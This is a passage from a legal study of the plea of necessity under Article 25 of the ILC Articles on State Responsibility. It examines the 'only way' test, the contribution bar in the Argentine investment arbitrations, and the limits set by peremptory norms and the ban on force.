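These rulings give little guidance to a state with a stronger case. Guinea had not proved any peril, and Burundi had not tried to find out how large its peril was. Neither tribunal needed to decide how good an alternative must be before it defeats the plea.

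### Can any state pass the test?

Read literally, the requirement is very hard to meet, because a state will nearly always have another hypothetical course of action, as Wilson (2012) points out in *The Enron v. Argentina Annulment Decision*. He quotes the legal scholar William Burke-White, who complained that investment tribunals had read the plea "so narrowly as to make it essentially unavailable to any state".

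Burke-White had in mind the awards on Argentina's financial crisis. In 2007 the *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals reasoned that "there are always many approaches to address and correct such critical events", so Argentina must have had another option. On that reasoning, no state could successfully plead necessity for its response to an economic crisis, whatever the facts. August Reinisch, another critic, would replace the strict test with a proportionality test.

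The objection is weaker when the state has a narrow aim. Mexico's embargo of 1829, for example, was meant only to keep one piece of news from the Spanish fleet. Reviving an economy is a much broader aim, and economists can always propose another policy for it.

Whether a breach counts as the only way also depends on how the tribunal describes the state's act. The *LG&E* tribunal, which also heard a claim against Argentina, found in 2006 that "an economic recovery package" was the only possible response to the crisis. Almost any set of measures would fit that description, so the tribunal never had to ask whether Argentina could have responded without breaching the investors' rights.

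Manton thinks that *LG&E* made the test meaningless and that *Enron* and *Sempra* made it unrealistic. He keeps the word "only" but argues that an alternative must be feasible and effective to count. It is feasible if the state can carry it out without endangering an essential interest, and effective if it would protect the interest at stake.

One proposal in the Argentine cases was for the country to adopt the US dollar as its currency. Manton doubts that Argentina still had the foreign reserves to do this, or that it would have helped, since tying the peso to the dollar was arguably part of the problem. He argues only that the tribunals should have examined both points before calling the proposal an alternative.

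The tribunals had held back partly because they did not want to tell a government which economic policy was best, but they did not have to decide that. In a 1934 case about Belgium's response to an economic crisis, Judge Dionisio Anzilotti said that the government was free to choose the measures it thought best, provided they were consistent with its international obligations. A tribunal can follow Anzilotti by asking only whether a workable lawful measure existed, even if the government would have preferred another.

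### The Enron committee's questions

Enron had brought its claim at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, whose awards cannot be appealed, though a committee can annul them on limited grounds. In July 2010 a committee annulled the *Enron* tribunal's ruling on necessity. The tribunal had accepted an economist's evidence that Argentina had other options, and concluded directly from it that Argentina failed the legal test. The committee found that the tribunal had applied an economist's opinion instead of the law, because it had never decided what "only way" meant.

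The committee listed the points the tribunal should have settled. Wilson welcomes the list as a framework for later tribunals, but the committee did not settle the points itself, saying that this was not its job.

The committee asked whether the availability of an unlawful alternative defeats the plea. If it does, a state with two unlawful ways of saving a city could plead necessity for neither, because each would be an alternative to the other. The committee suggested instead that the plea should fail only if the state could have acted lawfully or committed a less grave breach. Manton thinks this is already the accepted meaning, since the International Law Commission refers to "otherwise lawful" means. But the only less serious breach he mentions is a breach of the *same* obligation. The committee's wording would also require a state to choose a minor breach of a fishing agreement over a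 major breach of a river treaty. That seems right in principle, though a tribunal would then have to compare breaches that harm different states in different ways.

The committee next asked whether a less effective lawful measure defeats the plea merely because it exists. In its example, an unlawful measure has a 90 per cent chance of being 90 per cent effective, and a lawful one has a 50 per cent chance of being 60 per cent effective. If a measure that fails achieves nothing, the unlawful measure is 81 per cent effective on average and the lawful one 30 per cent.

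Manton rejects this arithmetic because the economists in the Argentine cases offered no such figures and a panel of lawyers could hardly produce them. He proposes a minimum threshold instead. A lawful measure that would safeguard the interest defeats the plea, even if the unlawful one would have done so more reliably, and a measure below the threshold doesn't count as an alternative. This test is easier to apply, but Manton doesn't say where the threshold lies, so it doesn't resolve the committee's example.

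Finally, the committee asked whether a tribunal should judge the alternatives with hindsight or by what a reasonable decision-maker could have known at the time. It also asked whether the state should have some leeway where reasonable people might disagree. Manton favours hindsight and no leeway, and reports that tribunals have generally taken this approach. He argues that an innocent state should not suffer because another state misjudged its own options.

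That argument is too broad, because it would apply equally to a mistake about the peril. A government that releases water from a cracked dam keeps the plea even if the dam turns out to have been sound, because the International Law Commission judges the peril on the evidence reasonably available at the time. If the dam was failing but workers later discover an old drainage tunnel that appeared on no plan, the plea fails under Manton's approach. Both governments made reasonable mistakes that harmed the state downstream, and it is hard to see why only the second should be responsible. The commission recognises that experts may disagree about the available means as well as the peril, but it states its rule on evidence only for the peril. Extending the rule to the means would be more consistent.

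### A hypothetical: a city without water

An earthquake breaks the only aqueduct to a city of two million people. Repairs will take six months, and the city has enough stored water for one. A lake on the border has plenty of water, but a treaty reserves it for the neighbouring state, which refuses to share any even though it could spare some. The government has three options.

| Option | Cost | Lawful? | Chance of keeping the city supplied |
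|---|---|---|---|
| Pump water from the lake | $10 million | No | 95 per cent |
| Bring water by ship and hire floating desalination plants | $2 billion | Yes | 90 per cent |
| Ration water and drill wells | $50 million | Yes | 40 per cent |

If "only way" is read literally, the plea fails because ships would probably work, and the government must spend 200 times as much for a slightly lower chance of success. If the test were instead whether the state had any *reasonable* alternative, the plea might well succeed for a poor country, because a tribunal could decide that its government shouldn't have to spend almost $2 billion to avoid taking water its neighbour doesn't need.

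Suppose the city has no port, so only the lake and the wells remain. The wells are not a reasonable alternative, since they would probably leave two million people without water. The literal reading gives the same result, but only narrowly. Manton would have the government prove its case on the balance of probabilities, so it must show that the wells would more likely than not have failed. It can do so if the wells had a 40 per cent chance of success. If they had a 55 per cent chance, it could not, and it would be expected to accept a 45 per cent risk of the city running dry. A tribunal could avoid that result by treating a measure as effective only if its chance of success is much better than even.

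The literal reading protects the neighbour's treaty rights from a government that merely wants to save money. It also fits the dam case, where the ICJ held that the extra cost of treating Budapest's water was not decisive. But it rules out decisions most people would consider sensible. A government that expects its plea to fail whatever it does also has less reason to take only the water it needs.

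The looser reading is more realistic about how governments act in emergencies, but it makes the injured state's rights depend on the budget of the state that breaches them, and governments tend to find expensive alternatives unreasonable. The drafting also counts against it, because the International Law Commission put the word "reasonable" in its article on distress but not in its article on necessity.

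Manton's test of feasibility and effectiveness falls between the two. The government must use the ships unless it cannot raise $2 billion, or could raise it only by, for example, closing hospitals. A rich state would have to pay, while a poor one might not. That is still harsh on the rich state, which did not cause the earthquake, but neither did the neighbour, and the treaty had already settled whose water it was. This reading keeps the words of Article 25 and removes much of the objection that no state could pass the test.

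A breach that is not the only way at first can become the only way once other means fail. In the Neptune case, Commissioner Pinkney said that a state must wait until other means have been "tried and found inadequate". The government of the city without a port has a month's supply of water, so it should start rationing and drilling at once while it prepares the pumps. If the wells are still dry after three weeks, pumping from the lake may have become the only way to supply the city.

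## Emergencies a state helped to create, and Argentina's financial crisis

A government may prove that it faced a grave peril and had no lawful way to avert it, yet still lose the plea of necessity because it helped to cause the emergency. This rule did not affect the outcome of the dam case, because Hungary's plea had already failed on other grounds. It mattered more in the claims that foreign investors brought over Argentina's response to its economic collapse in 2001. The tribunals disagreed about almost every condition of Article 25, although they were considering the same crisis.

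### What the bar is for

Manton notes that two of the tribunals in the Argentine cases traced the contribution bar to the general principle that a state cannot take advantage of its own wrong. The bar also affects what governments do before an emergency. Suppose a state can maintain a river dam for $20 million a year. If it neglects the dam, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that it will have to release the water onto a neighbour's farmland, which would do $500 million of damage. Neglect therefore costs the neighbour an average of $50 million a year. If necessity excused the release and the state owed nothing for it, the state would save $20 million a year by neglecting the dam. Under the contribution bar, the release is a wrong and the state must pay for the damage, so maintaining the dam is cheaper.

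A state's contribution to the emergency must be substantial to bar a plea of necessity, but the wording of this rule is still stricter than the "due to" test for force majeure and distress. The International Law Commission explains only that necessity "needs to be more narrowly confined". It is more lenient towards distress because saving lives comes first, and it accepts that the state will often have contributed indirectly to the danger. A captain should still be able to save the crew, for example, even if the navy's neglect of repairs helped to endanger them. A state loses the plea of force majeure if it created the impossibility itself, as Burundi did by its own decision in its dispute with Libya.

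The element of choice in necessity is a good reason to ask more of the state, though it does not settle how much more.

### The objection that every crisis begins at home

In 1980, Roberto Ago asked whether it was fair to deny any excuse to a state in extreme danger because it had contributed to the situation, for instance through "too lax a financial policy". Governments set budgets, collect taxes and supervise banks, so a critic can find a domestic cause for nearly any economic crisis.

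West Germany gave the Sixth Committee the example of a state that fails to mark a newly discovered reef, where a tanker then runs aground and begins to leak oil. West Germany thought it would be unfair to forbid the state to bomb the wreck to protect its coast, unless the state had caused the accident deliberately. Brazil, Finland and Italy supported barring the plea of necessity when a state had contributed to the emergency, while Israel, Tunisia, the United States and Argentina had doubts.

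Manton finds little sign in earlier decisions of a bar on pleading necessity when a state helped to create the emergency. In the *Orinoco* case of 1905, Venezuela had granted a French company a concession on territory that Colombia also claimed, then gave way to Colombia to avoid war. The commission called the grant a "grave error" but still accepted what was in substance a plea of necessity.

In 2010 the *Enron* annulment committee asked, but did not answer, whether a state's contribution to an emergency must be deliberate to bar the plea, or whether recklessness, negligence or something less is enough. The main proposals for narrowing the bar would make it depend on intention, on what the government could have foreseen, or on whether its conduct was the main cause.

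Suppose the currencies of three countries collapse. In each country, government policy caused 40 per cent of the damage and a fall in world export prices caused the rest. The first government overspent for years despite its central bank's warnings. The second followed a programme endorsed by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial trouble. In the third country, officials planned the collapse to escape the country's foreign debts.

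A forty per cent contribution is surely substantial, so the International Law Commission's test bars all three governments from pleading necessity. A main-cause test would bar none of them, not even the one whose officials planned the collapse. That test also fits badly with Article 25, because, as the *Suez* tribunal pointed out in 2010, the operative word is "contribute", not "cause" or "create". A foreseeability test would bar the overspenders and the planners but not the government that followed the IMF's advice, and an intention test would bar only the planners.

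Manton favours the intention test, under which a state should lose the plea only if it meant to create the emergency or knew that its acts were virtually certain to do so. He relies partly on legal scholar Alan Sykes, who points out that the officials responsible for imprudent policies often do not bear the costs, which fall mostly on ordinary citizens. Denying the plea may therefore do little to make officials careful. Manton adds that a state that succeeds in the plea may still have to compensate for the losses it caused. In the dam example, having to pay $500 million for the release would give the state the same reason to maintain the dam as barring the plea would.

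That last argument works only if compensation is due, which the commission's Articles leave open. The intention test would also need a change in the law, since neither Article 25 nor its commentary mentions intention. A foreseeability test is easier to reconcile with the text, because a tribunal could decline to call a contribution substantial if no reasonable government would have seen the danger. It also distinguishes recklessness from bad luck. Its weakness is that a crisis can seem more foreseeable in hindsight than it was, because the warnings that proved right stand out more than those that proved wrong.

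### Argentina's collapse

The *Continental Casualty* award, published by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, bases its account of the crisis largely on a later review by the IMF's evaluation office. In 1991 Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar to end inflation that had reached 27 per cent a month. The central bank could issue only as many pesos as its foreign reserves covered. People could save, borrow and sign contracts in dollars, and by the end of 2000 more than 70 per cent of private deposits were in dollars. Inflation fell to single digits within about two years, and from 1991 to 1998 the economy grew by nearly 6 per cent a year.

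Several shocks then came from abroad. Russia's default in August 1998 frightened lenders away from developing economies. Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued its currency in early 1999. The dollar rose, and the peso rose with it, which made Argentine exports expensive. Argentina could not devalue without abandoning the fixed rate. But the government also increased spending before the 1999 election. Public debt rose from 37.7 per cent of national output at the end of 1997 to 62 per cent at the end of 2001.

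In December 2001 Argentina's government restricted bank withdrawals to stop a run on the banks. The IMF withheld its next loan payment because Argentina had missed its budget targets. Dozens of people died in the riots and looting that followed. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned, and Argentina had five presidents in about ten days. The country defaulted on its debts, including $141 billion owed abroad, in what was then the largest default by any state. Output fell by about 10 per cent in 2002, unemployment passed 20 per cent, and more than half of the urban population fell below the poverty line.

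In January 2002 Argentina's Congress declared a public emergency and the government gave up the fixed exchange rate. Under the emergency law and later decrees, it converted dollar deposits, debts and utility charges into pesos, a step known as "pesification". The dollar soon cost more than three pesos.

This hurt foreign investors in the gas industry badly. They had bought shares in Argentine gas companies in the 1990s, when the government promised to calculate charges in dollars and raise them with US inflation. The licences also ruled out price freezes, and any change to their basic rules needed the gas company's consent. When the government converted charges at one peso to the dollar, a service that had earned a company one dollar now earned it less than 35 cents. The American companies CMS, Enron, Sempra and LG&E brought claims. CMS had filed its claim on 26 July 2001, before the collapse,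 according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's case summary, *CMS v. Argentina* (2011). Argentina had already suspended the inflation adjustments.

Continental Casualty, an insurer based in Illinois, had a different complaint because the crisis measures cut the value of the bank deposits, treasury bills and government bonds held by its Argentine insurance company.

All five companies relied on the 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina, which protects investors against unfair treatment and uncompensated expropriation. Argentina raised two defences, the plea of necessity and Article XI of the treaty. Under Article XI, the treaty "shall not preclude" measures necessary to maintain public order or protect a state's "essential security interests".

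### Five awards on one crisis

The *CMS* tribunal ruled first, in May 2005. It accepted that the crisis was severe and the danger of total economic collapse justified government action. But it held that the "relative effect" of the crisis was not enough to excuse the breach, and did not say what would have been enough. It also found that Argentina had other options, such as direct subsidies to the people and industries affected. On Argentina's own contribution to the crisis, the tribunal traced the causes to the economic troubles of the 1980s and the policies of the 1990s, and held that foreign causes did not relieve Argentina of responsibility.

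The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals reached the same result in 2007 with even less explanation. They observed that the crisis had both domestic and foreign causes and inferred that Argentina's contribution was substantial. Manton rightly objects that this does not follow. A crisis can have both kinds of cause even if one kind did nearly all the damage.

Between those awards, in October 2006, the *LG&E* tribunal accepted Argentina's defence. It found that the crisis had threatened the state's political and economic survival, and applied the "only way" test loosely. It held that LG&E had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis, and noted the government's desire to slow the crisis's effects. The tribunal excused Argentina only from December 2001 to April 2003, and awarded damages for losses outside that period.

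The *Continental Casualty* tribunal decided the case in September 2008 under Article XI alone. It considered each alternative to Argentina's measures in turn. Argentina had already tried voluntary debt exchanges in 2001 without restoring confidence. Adopting the dollar outright, which no economy of that size had done, would have needed support that the United States was not offering. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that Argentina could have devalued the peso and left debts in dollars, quoting a study's warning that this would bankrupt debtors across the economy.

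The tribunal in *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic* assessed Argentina's contribution to the crisis by asking whether the country had acted reasonably. It gave weight to the support that Argentina's policies had received from the IMF and other governments. In October 1998 the head of the IMF had called the country's recent record "exemplary". The tribunal concluded that Argentina's past conduct did not prevent it from relying on Article XI. According to Vis-Dunbar (2008), the tribunal dismissed all the claims except one, about treasury bills that Argentina restructured after the worst of the crisis had passed.

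| Case | Peril | Alternatives | Argentina's contribution | Rule applied | Sum awarded, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS* (2005) | Severe, but not enough to excuse the breach | Others existed | Substantial | Article 25, with its conditions carried over into Article XI | $133.2 million |
| *LG&E* (2006) | The state's survival was at stake | A recovery package was the only response | Not proved by the investor | Article XI, supported by Article 25 | $57.4 million |
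| *Enron* (2007) | No threat to the state's existence | Others existed | Substantial | Article 25, treated as inseparable from Article XI | $106.2 million, annulled in 2010 |
| *Sempra* (2007) | No threat to the state's existence | Others existed | Substantial | Article 25, treated as inseparable from Article XI | $128.3 million, annulled in 2010 |
| *Continental Casualty* (2008) | Public order and essential security were at stake | None reasonably available for the main measures | No bar, because Argentina had acted reasonably | Article XI alone | $2.8 million of the $112 million claimed |

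### How tribunals confused the clause with the plea

The *CMS* tribunal rejected Argentina's argument that each state could decide for itself whether Article XI applied. It then held that its review must cover the conditions of customary law as well as those of the treaty. In effect, this added the "only way" test and the contribution bar to Article XI, which mentions neither.

The committee that reviewed the *CMS* award in September 2007 explained the mistake, calling Article XI a "threshold requirement". If the clause applies, the treaty's main obligations do not, so the state has committed no breach and needs no excuse. Article 25 becomes relevant only after a tribunal has found a breach. Similarly, if a canal treaty permits closure during epidemics, a state that closes the canal during an epidemic does not breach the treaty by doing so.

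The order matters because a state can satisfy the clause and still fail Article 25. A tribunal that begins with Article 25, or treats the two as one rule, may order a state to pay for conduct that the treaty allowed. If the clause applies, there is also no breach for which the investor can claim damages, whereas a state that relies on Article 25 may still owe compensation.

The *CMS* committee nevertheless left the ruling on necessity in place. ICSID annulment committees can annul an award if the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers, but not merely because it got the law wrong. Argentina therefore remained liable for $133.2 million on reasoning that the committee considered mistaken. In June 2010 the *Sempra* committee treated a similar mistake more harshly, annulling the award on the ground that the tribunal had not applied Article XI at all. A month later the *Enron* committee annulled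 an award on a different ground. It criticised the tribunal for relying on an economist's opinion to decide whether Argentina had contributed to the crisis and whether it had alternatives.

These decisions are hard to reconcile, because the *CMS* and *Sempra* tribunals conflated the clause and the plea in much the same way, yet only the *CMS* award survived annulment proceedings. The *CMS* committee's distinction between the clause and the plea is still persuasive, because it follows from the words of Article XI and from the difference between primary and secondary rules.

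After separating the clause from the plea, tribunals still had to decide what "necessary" meant in Article XI. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal used World Trade Organization (WTO) law. It reasoned that the clause came from older American commercial treaties, which reflected the exceptions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Under WTO decisions, a measure may be necessary without being indispensable. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how far the measure serves it, and how much it restricts trade. An alternative does not count if it is merely theoretical or would impose an undue burden, such as prohibitive cost.

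This test is much easier to meet than the "only way" requirement of Article 25. The tribunal also gave Argentina some leeway in judging its situation, remarking that "a time of grave crisis is not the time for nice judgments". As part of the test of necessity, however, it asked whether different policies earlier could have prevented the crisis, which is the same concern that underlies the contribution bar.

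The comparison with trade law has a weakness. The International Law Commission points out that WTO disputes focus on ending a breach, not on repairing past losses. A generous exception in trade law lets a restriction continue, but the complaining state would seldom have recovered its past losses anyway. In an investment case, an equally generous exception can leave a company with no compensation for what it has already lost. This is a reason to examine the state's alternatives more closely than a trade panel might, though it does not mean that Article XI requires the "only way" test, which the parties could have written into the treaty.

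Sloane worries that a state could get "two bites at the apple" by relying first on an emergency clause and then, if that fails, on Article 25. Under a clause like Article XI, the second attempt will rarely help, because a state that cannot meet the clause's easier test is unlikely to meet Article 25's harder one. The danger is greater with a narrow clause. If a treaty allows emergency measures only in wartime and a state breaches it during a drought, Article 25 might excuse what the clause does not allow. A tribunal would have to decide whether the parties chose the narrow wording to exclude other emergencies or simply did not think about them.

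### Why the tribunals disagreed

Differences in the evidence explain part of the split. The *Enron* tribunal relied on the investor's economist, while the *Continental Casualty* tribunal relied heavily on the IMF's review of its own part in the crisis. A tribunal that reads the IMF's praise for Argentina's policies will find it harder to call them reckless. *Continental Casualty* also concerned different measures from the gas cases. But these differences do little to explain why *CMS* and *LG&E* reached different results, since both concerned gas charges, the same emergency law and the same treaty.

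The choice of arbitrators may also explain why the tribunals disagreed. Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over the *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals, so their agreement counts for less than that of three unconnected panels. But two of the three *LG&E* arbitrators had also joined awards that rejected Argentina's plea, Francisco Rezek in *CMS* and Albert Jan van den Berg in *Enron*. The choice of arbitrators therefore cannot explain the whole disagreement.

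A state that pleads necessity must ordinarily prove that it meets every condition, including that it did not contribute substantially to the emergency. The *LG&E* tribunal, without explaining why, instead required the investor to prove that Argentina had contributed substantially. If two equally convincing economists disagree about the causes of a crisis, the state loses on this issue under the ordinary rule and wins under the *LG&E* approach. This difference in the burden of proof does not explain why the *LG&E* tribunal saw a threat to Argentina's survival and the *Enron* tribunal did not.

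The vagueness of the conditions explains most of the remaining disagreement between the tribunals. No tribunal said how much of a crisis a government must cause before its contribution is substantial, or how close to collapse an economy must be, so arbitrators could accept the same account of events and still give opposite answers. *Continental Casualty* is a partial exception, because its result also depended on a more lenient rule. The tribunal expressly left open whether Argentina's main measures satisfied Article 25, so the case should not count as a decision that they did.

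### Later awards

Tribunals continued to reject Argentina's plea in most later cases. Many of the claimants came from European countries whose treaties had no equivalent of Article XI, so Argentina had to rely on Article 25.

As Manton recounts, the *National Grid* tribunal held in 2008 that Argentina had contributed enough to its crisis by creating structural weaknesses that left it exposed to foreign shocks. In 2010 the *Suez* tribunal listed Argentina's contributions as excessive spending, poor tax collection, slow reactions to early signs of trouble, weak efforts to develop exports, and political infighting. It added that if global factors alone had caused the crisis, other countries should have suffered as badly. Manton replies that Argentina had never denied playing a part, and that the tribunal still had to decide whether that part was large enough. The *EDF* tribunal in 2012 relied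 on little more than a newspaper column in which a former Argentine president admitted that the country had contributed to its crisis.

In 2011, a majority of the *Impregilo* tribunal held that a state can contribute to an emergency without intending to, including through "well-intended but ill-conceived policies". The majority feared that a test of intention would force tribunals to attribute underhand motives to a series of governments. That objection is fair, but identifying ill-conceived policies requires tribunals to judge years of economic management, which may be no easier.

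*El Paso*, also decided in 2011, was another claim under the American treaty. A majority held that Argentina could not rely on Article XI because it had contributed to the crisis. The majority applied this bar as a general principle of law rather than as a condition taken directly from Article 25.

Brigitte Stern, a French arbitrator who sat in both *Impregilo* and *El Paso*, disagreed with her colleagues on contribution. She argued that tribunals should not lightly assume that a state contributed to an economic crisis when markets are more powerful than governments. She asked whether the United States should bear responsibility for the worldwide subprime mortgage crisis because its regulators had not supervised the banks adequately. Her example shows how widely states could lose the plea if any serious failure of supervision counted as contribution. But like the *LG&E* tribunal, she would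 require the investor to prove contribution, which is difficult when the government holds most of the records.

Zimbabwe's case in *Von Pezold* (2015) was much easier to decide. The tribunal found that the government had supported the people occupying the farms and was "one of the primary instigators" of the emergency it pleaded. Zimbabwe would have lost under both the intention test and the International Law Commission's test.

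In December 2016 the *Urbaser* tribunal accepted Argentina's plea of necessity for its emergency measures. The claimants were shareholders in a company that supplied water and sewerage services in Greater Buenos Aires. Six years earlier, the *Suez* tribunal had rejected the same plea in a dispute about the same crisis and the same kind of service in the same urban area.

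## Obligations that necessity can never excuse, and the use of force

Tribunals could consider Argentina's plea because the obligations it had breached were promises to investors. For some other obligations, a state cannot plead necessity, however grave the emergency. Under Article 26 of the ILC's Articles, no circumstance excuses the breach of a peremptory norm. Article 25(2)(a) also bars the plea if the obligation itself excludes it. Most arguments about these limits concern armed force, which Germany called a necessity in 1914.

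### Peremptory norms

A peremptory norm is a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation, so states cannot contract out of it. Acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states is enough to establish such a norm. Only a later rule of the same rank can change it. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void.

Manton derives Article 26 from these features. If two states cannot permit genocide by treaty, an ordinary rule of custom cannot permit it either, and nobody has suggested that the plea of necessity is more than an ordinary rule of custom.

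The fullest recent statement is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with commentary. Conclusion 18 restates Article 26. The commentary adds that a state cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm even if the excuse itself involves one, so one genocide can never justify another.

An annex lists eight norms that the ILC had already called peremptory: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture; the basic rules of the law of armed conflict; and the right of self-determination. The ILC did not test these norms against its own criteria, so the list is better evidence of the ILC's past views than of what states accept.

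The UN General Assembly discussed the conclusions in December 2022 but did not endorse them, and it postponed further consideration to a later session. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, a history of the topic updated in March 2026, lists no later decision.

Tribunals have rarely had to apply Article 26 to necessity. The International Law Commission cites *Von Pezold*, in which the tribunal also relied on Article 26 against Zimbabwe, but concedes that the tribunal never found the ban on racial discrimination to be peremptory. The tribunal needed that finding because Article 26 applies only to peremptory norms.

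### The law of armed conflict and military necessity

An obligation can exclude the plea of necessity without being peremptory. Manton thinks that few obligations, if any, exclude it expressly, so tribunals must usually infer the exclusion from a rule's purpose.

The law of armed conflict is the clearest example. A besieged army may be able to feed its soldiers only by starving its prisoners, but the duty to feed prisoners is meant for such situations. If danger to the state were an excuse, the duty would lapse when prisoners most needed it. According to the ICRC, this body of law excludes the plea of necessity except where one of its rules expressly provides for it.

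Some rules of the law of armed conflict contain an exception for military necessity, such as the rule on destroying enemy property in the 1907 Hague Regulations, which the International Law Commission cites. A commander who blows up a bridge to stop an advancing column may meet that exception, in which case there is no breach. The ban on killing prisoners has no such exception, so a commander who shoots prisoners because guarding them slows the march cannot rely on military necessity.

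If an army could plead necessity whenever a rule made no exception for military necessity, the drafters' choice to omit that exception would have no effect.

Article 25(2)(a) excludes only necessity, whereas Article 26, which covers peremptory norms, excludes all six circumstances. For example, the duty to let prisoners of war write home is probably not peremptory. A government cannot plead necessity to excuse stopping their letters, but it might plead force majeure if bombing had destroyed every postal route.

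### Should any rule be closed to every emergency?

Governments that torture or massacre people often say they face an emergency. If emergencies excused these acts, the bans on them would fail in the situations for which states made them. The plea of necessity also depends on weighing interests, and the state invoking it does this first, usually without a judge. If it wrongly suspends a debt, it can repay the money later, but it cannot undo a genocide. When a rule has no exceptions, a prison guard can also know in advance that an order to torture is unlawful, whatever reasons the government gives.

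The objection to such rules is that obeying them could lead to catastrophe. Suppose police are holding a foreign national who has hidden canisters of a deadly pathogen in a large city. The canisters will open in six hours and kill a million people. The police know they have the right person and that only torture will reveal where the canisters are. Torture would still be wrongful under Article 26, even though necessity can excuse breaching an ordinary obligation to save far fewer lives.

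The reply that real police never know all this doesn't answer the objection on its own. Even if police who felt certain were right in only one case in a hundred, an exception would mean torturing ninety-nine people for nothing and saving a million, and a simple count of the harm would still favour it.

A stronger reply is that the exception would have effects outside the imagined case. A state that is allowed to torture in an extreme emergency has a reason to train interrogators to do it, and officials can then describe smaller threats as extreme ones. Other states can rarely check the secret intelligence behind such a claim.

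Article 26 also can't physically stop the police from acting, but it makes the state responsible afterwards. A government that saved the city by torture would have to accept that it had done wrong and make reparation. This makes the rule less harsh but doesn't remove the objection, because the only act that could have saved a million people would still be wrongful. Anyone who defends the absolute ban has to accept that result in order to protect people in more common cases, where the claimed emergency is false or exaggerated.

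An absolute bar on pleading necessity is easier to accept for genocide than for the use of force. It is hard to imagine an emergency that only genocide could avert, but a small armed operation could save many lives.

### Is the whole ban on force peremptory?

Imagine that an armed group is holding forty foreign tourists in a remote valley and will kill them at dawn. The local government cannot reach them and refuses to let anyone else try. The tourists' home state sends in helicopters, frees them and leaves within two hours. The raid could plausibly meet the ordinary conditions of Article 25, but there is an argument that the plea is not available at all:

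1. No circumstance precluding wrongfulness can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm.
2. The ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is a peremptory norm.
3. The raid breaches that ban unless the local government consents, the UN Security Council authorises it, or it is lawful self-defence.
4. If none of these applies, necessity cannot excuse the raid.

Manton supports the second premise with statements by many states, the ICJ and the ILC. He follows the legal scholar Olivier Corten and James Crawford, who say that the three situations listed in the third premise, in which force is lawful, fall outside the ban. On this reading, the ban can still be peremptory, and a state that acts in self-defence has not breached it. The structure of the ILC's Articles supports this reading. Self-defence is one of the six circumstances covered by Article 26, so if it only excused breaches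 of a peremptory ban on force, Article 26 would rule it out.

The counter-argument rejects the second premise. In 1980 Roberto Ago and the ILC distinguished aggression from lesser uses of force, and left open whether necessity might excuse the lesser ones. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Article 26 applies only to peremptory norms.
2. The ban on aggression is peremptory, but the ban on lesser uses of force is not.
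3. Some forcible acts are too limited to count as aggression.
4. Article 26 therefore does not prevent a state from pleading necessity for them.

The International Law Commission's 2001 and 2022 lists of peremptory norms give this argument some support, because both include aggression rather than the use of force in general. But the Commission explains that in 2022 it reused its earlier wording without trying to define the scope of each norm. It also recalls that in 1966 it called the Charter's law on the use of force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule. The 2022 list therefore doesn't settle the dispute. The scholar James Green questioned in 2011 whether the ban on force is peremptory, though he accepted that an "overwhelming majority" believe it is.

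Even if only the ban on aggression is peremptory, a plea of necessity for lesser force faces other obstacles. As Manton recounts, the Netherlands and Mexico argued in 1980 that any use of force would seriously impair an essential interest of the state attacked. This goes too far, since a two-hour rescue in an empty valley may do that state little harm. Romania, Tunisia and Egypt argued instead that the UN Charter implicitly excludes necessity.

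The argument from the Charter is stronger because the Charter already provides for emergencies by letting the Security Council authorise force and allowing self-defence against an armed attack. If a state could plead necessity without an attack or the Security Council's approval, those limits would mean little. This is a reason to exclude the plea under Article 25(2)(a), and it applies to minor uses of force whether or not the ban on them is peremptory. The raid would then be lawful only if the law on force itself allowed it, for example if an attack on citizens abroad gave their state a right of self-defence.

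### Why the ILC left force to the primary rules

Ago did not hold to his distinction. Manton quotes him telling the ILC in June 1980 that "it had been agreed" that necessity could never justify armed force. Later that year, several governments, including Chile, India and Italy, opposed any use of the plea to justify force, and Corten found no government that argued for it.

In 1999 Crawford proposed leaving humanitarian intervention (the use of force to protect people from their own government) out of the article on necessity. He reasoned that if modern custom allowed such intervention in limited cases, it would not breach the ban on force and would need no excuse. If custom did not allow it, he saw no reason to treat it differently from any other unlawful use of force. The International Law Commission adopted this approach in 2001, stating that Article 25 does not cover whether humanitarian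 intervention without UN authority may be lawful.

Taken alone, Crawford's argument would rule out every plea of necessity, because every primary rule either permits an act or forbids it, and the plea exists for acts that a rule forbids. The argument works for force only because the rules on force are peremptory or already define which emergencies count. The ILC's choice therefore still depends on one of the two exclusions.

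The ICJ's *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 offers indirect support. After mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 people, Britain swept the channel without Albania's consent, and told the court that it had an "urgent necessity" to secure the evidence. The court rejected this "right of intervention", warning that the most powerful states would be the ones to use it. Corten infers that the court would have been even less willing to accept necessity as an excuse for an act it classed as a breach of the Charter's ban on force. The inference is reasonable, but Britain had argued for a right of self-help rather than the modern plea of necessity.

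Some scholars have defended a wider plea of necessity. Manton cites Jean Raby on protecting nationals abroad, Oscar Schachter on attacking terrorists in another country, and Ian Johnstone on both counter-terrorism and humanitarian intervention. Britain, by contrast, opposed the plea in 1998 as open to "very serious abuse", but wanted distress to cover cross-border humanitarian action. This would not have avoided the problem, because Article 26 applies to distress too.

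### Belgium in the Congo and Kosovo

In July 1960, days after the Congo became independent from Belgium, Belgian troops intervened to protect Belgians and other Europeans. Ago cited the intervention as a case of necessity, and the Belgian prime minister had spoken of "absolute necessity". But Manton points out that in the Security Council Belgium relied mainly on a right to protect its nationals and denied interfering in Congolese affairs. The Congo called the intervention aggression.

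Ago thought it significant that no Security Council member denied that necessity existed in principle. Manton replies that they had no reason to deny a plea that Belgium had not clearly made. The record supports Manton. Even the International Law Commission, which says Belgium invoked necessity, accepts that the Council did not discuss the plea as such.

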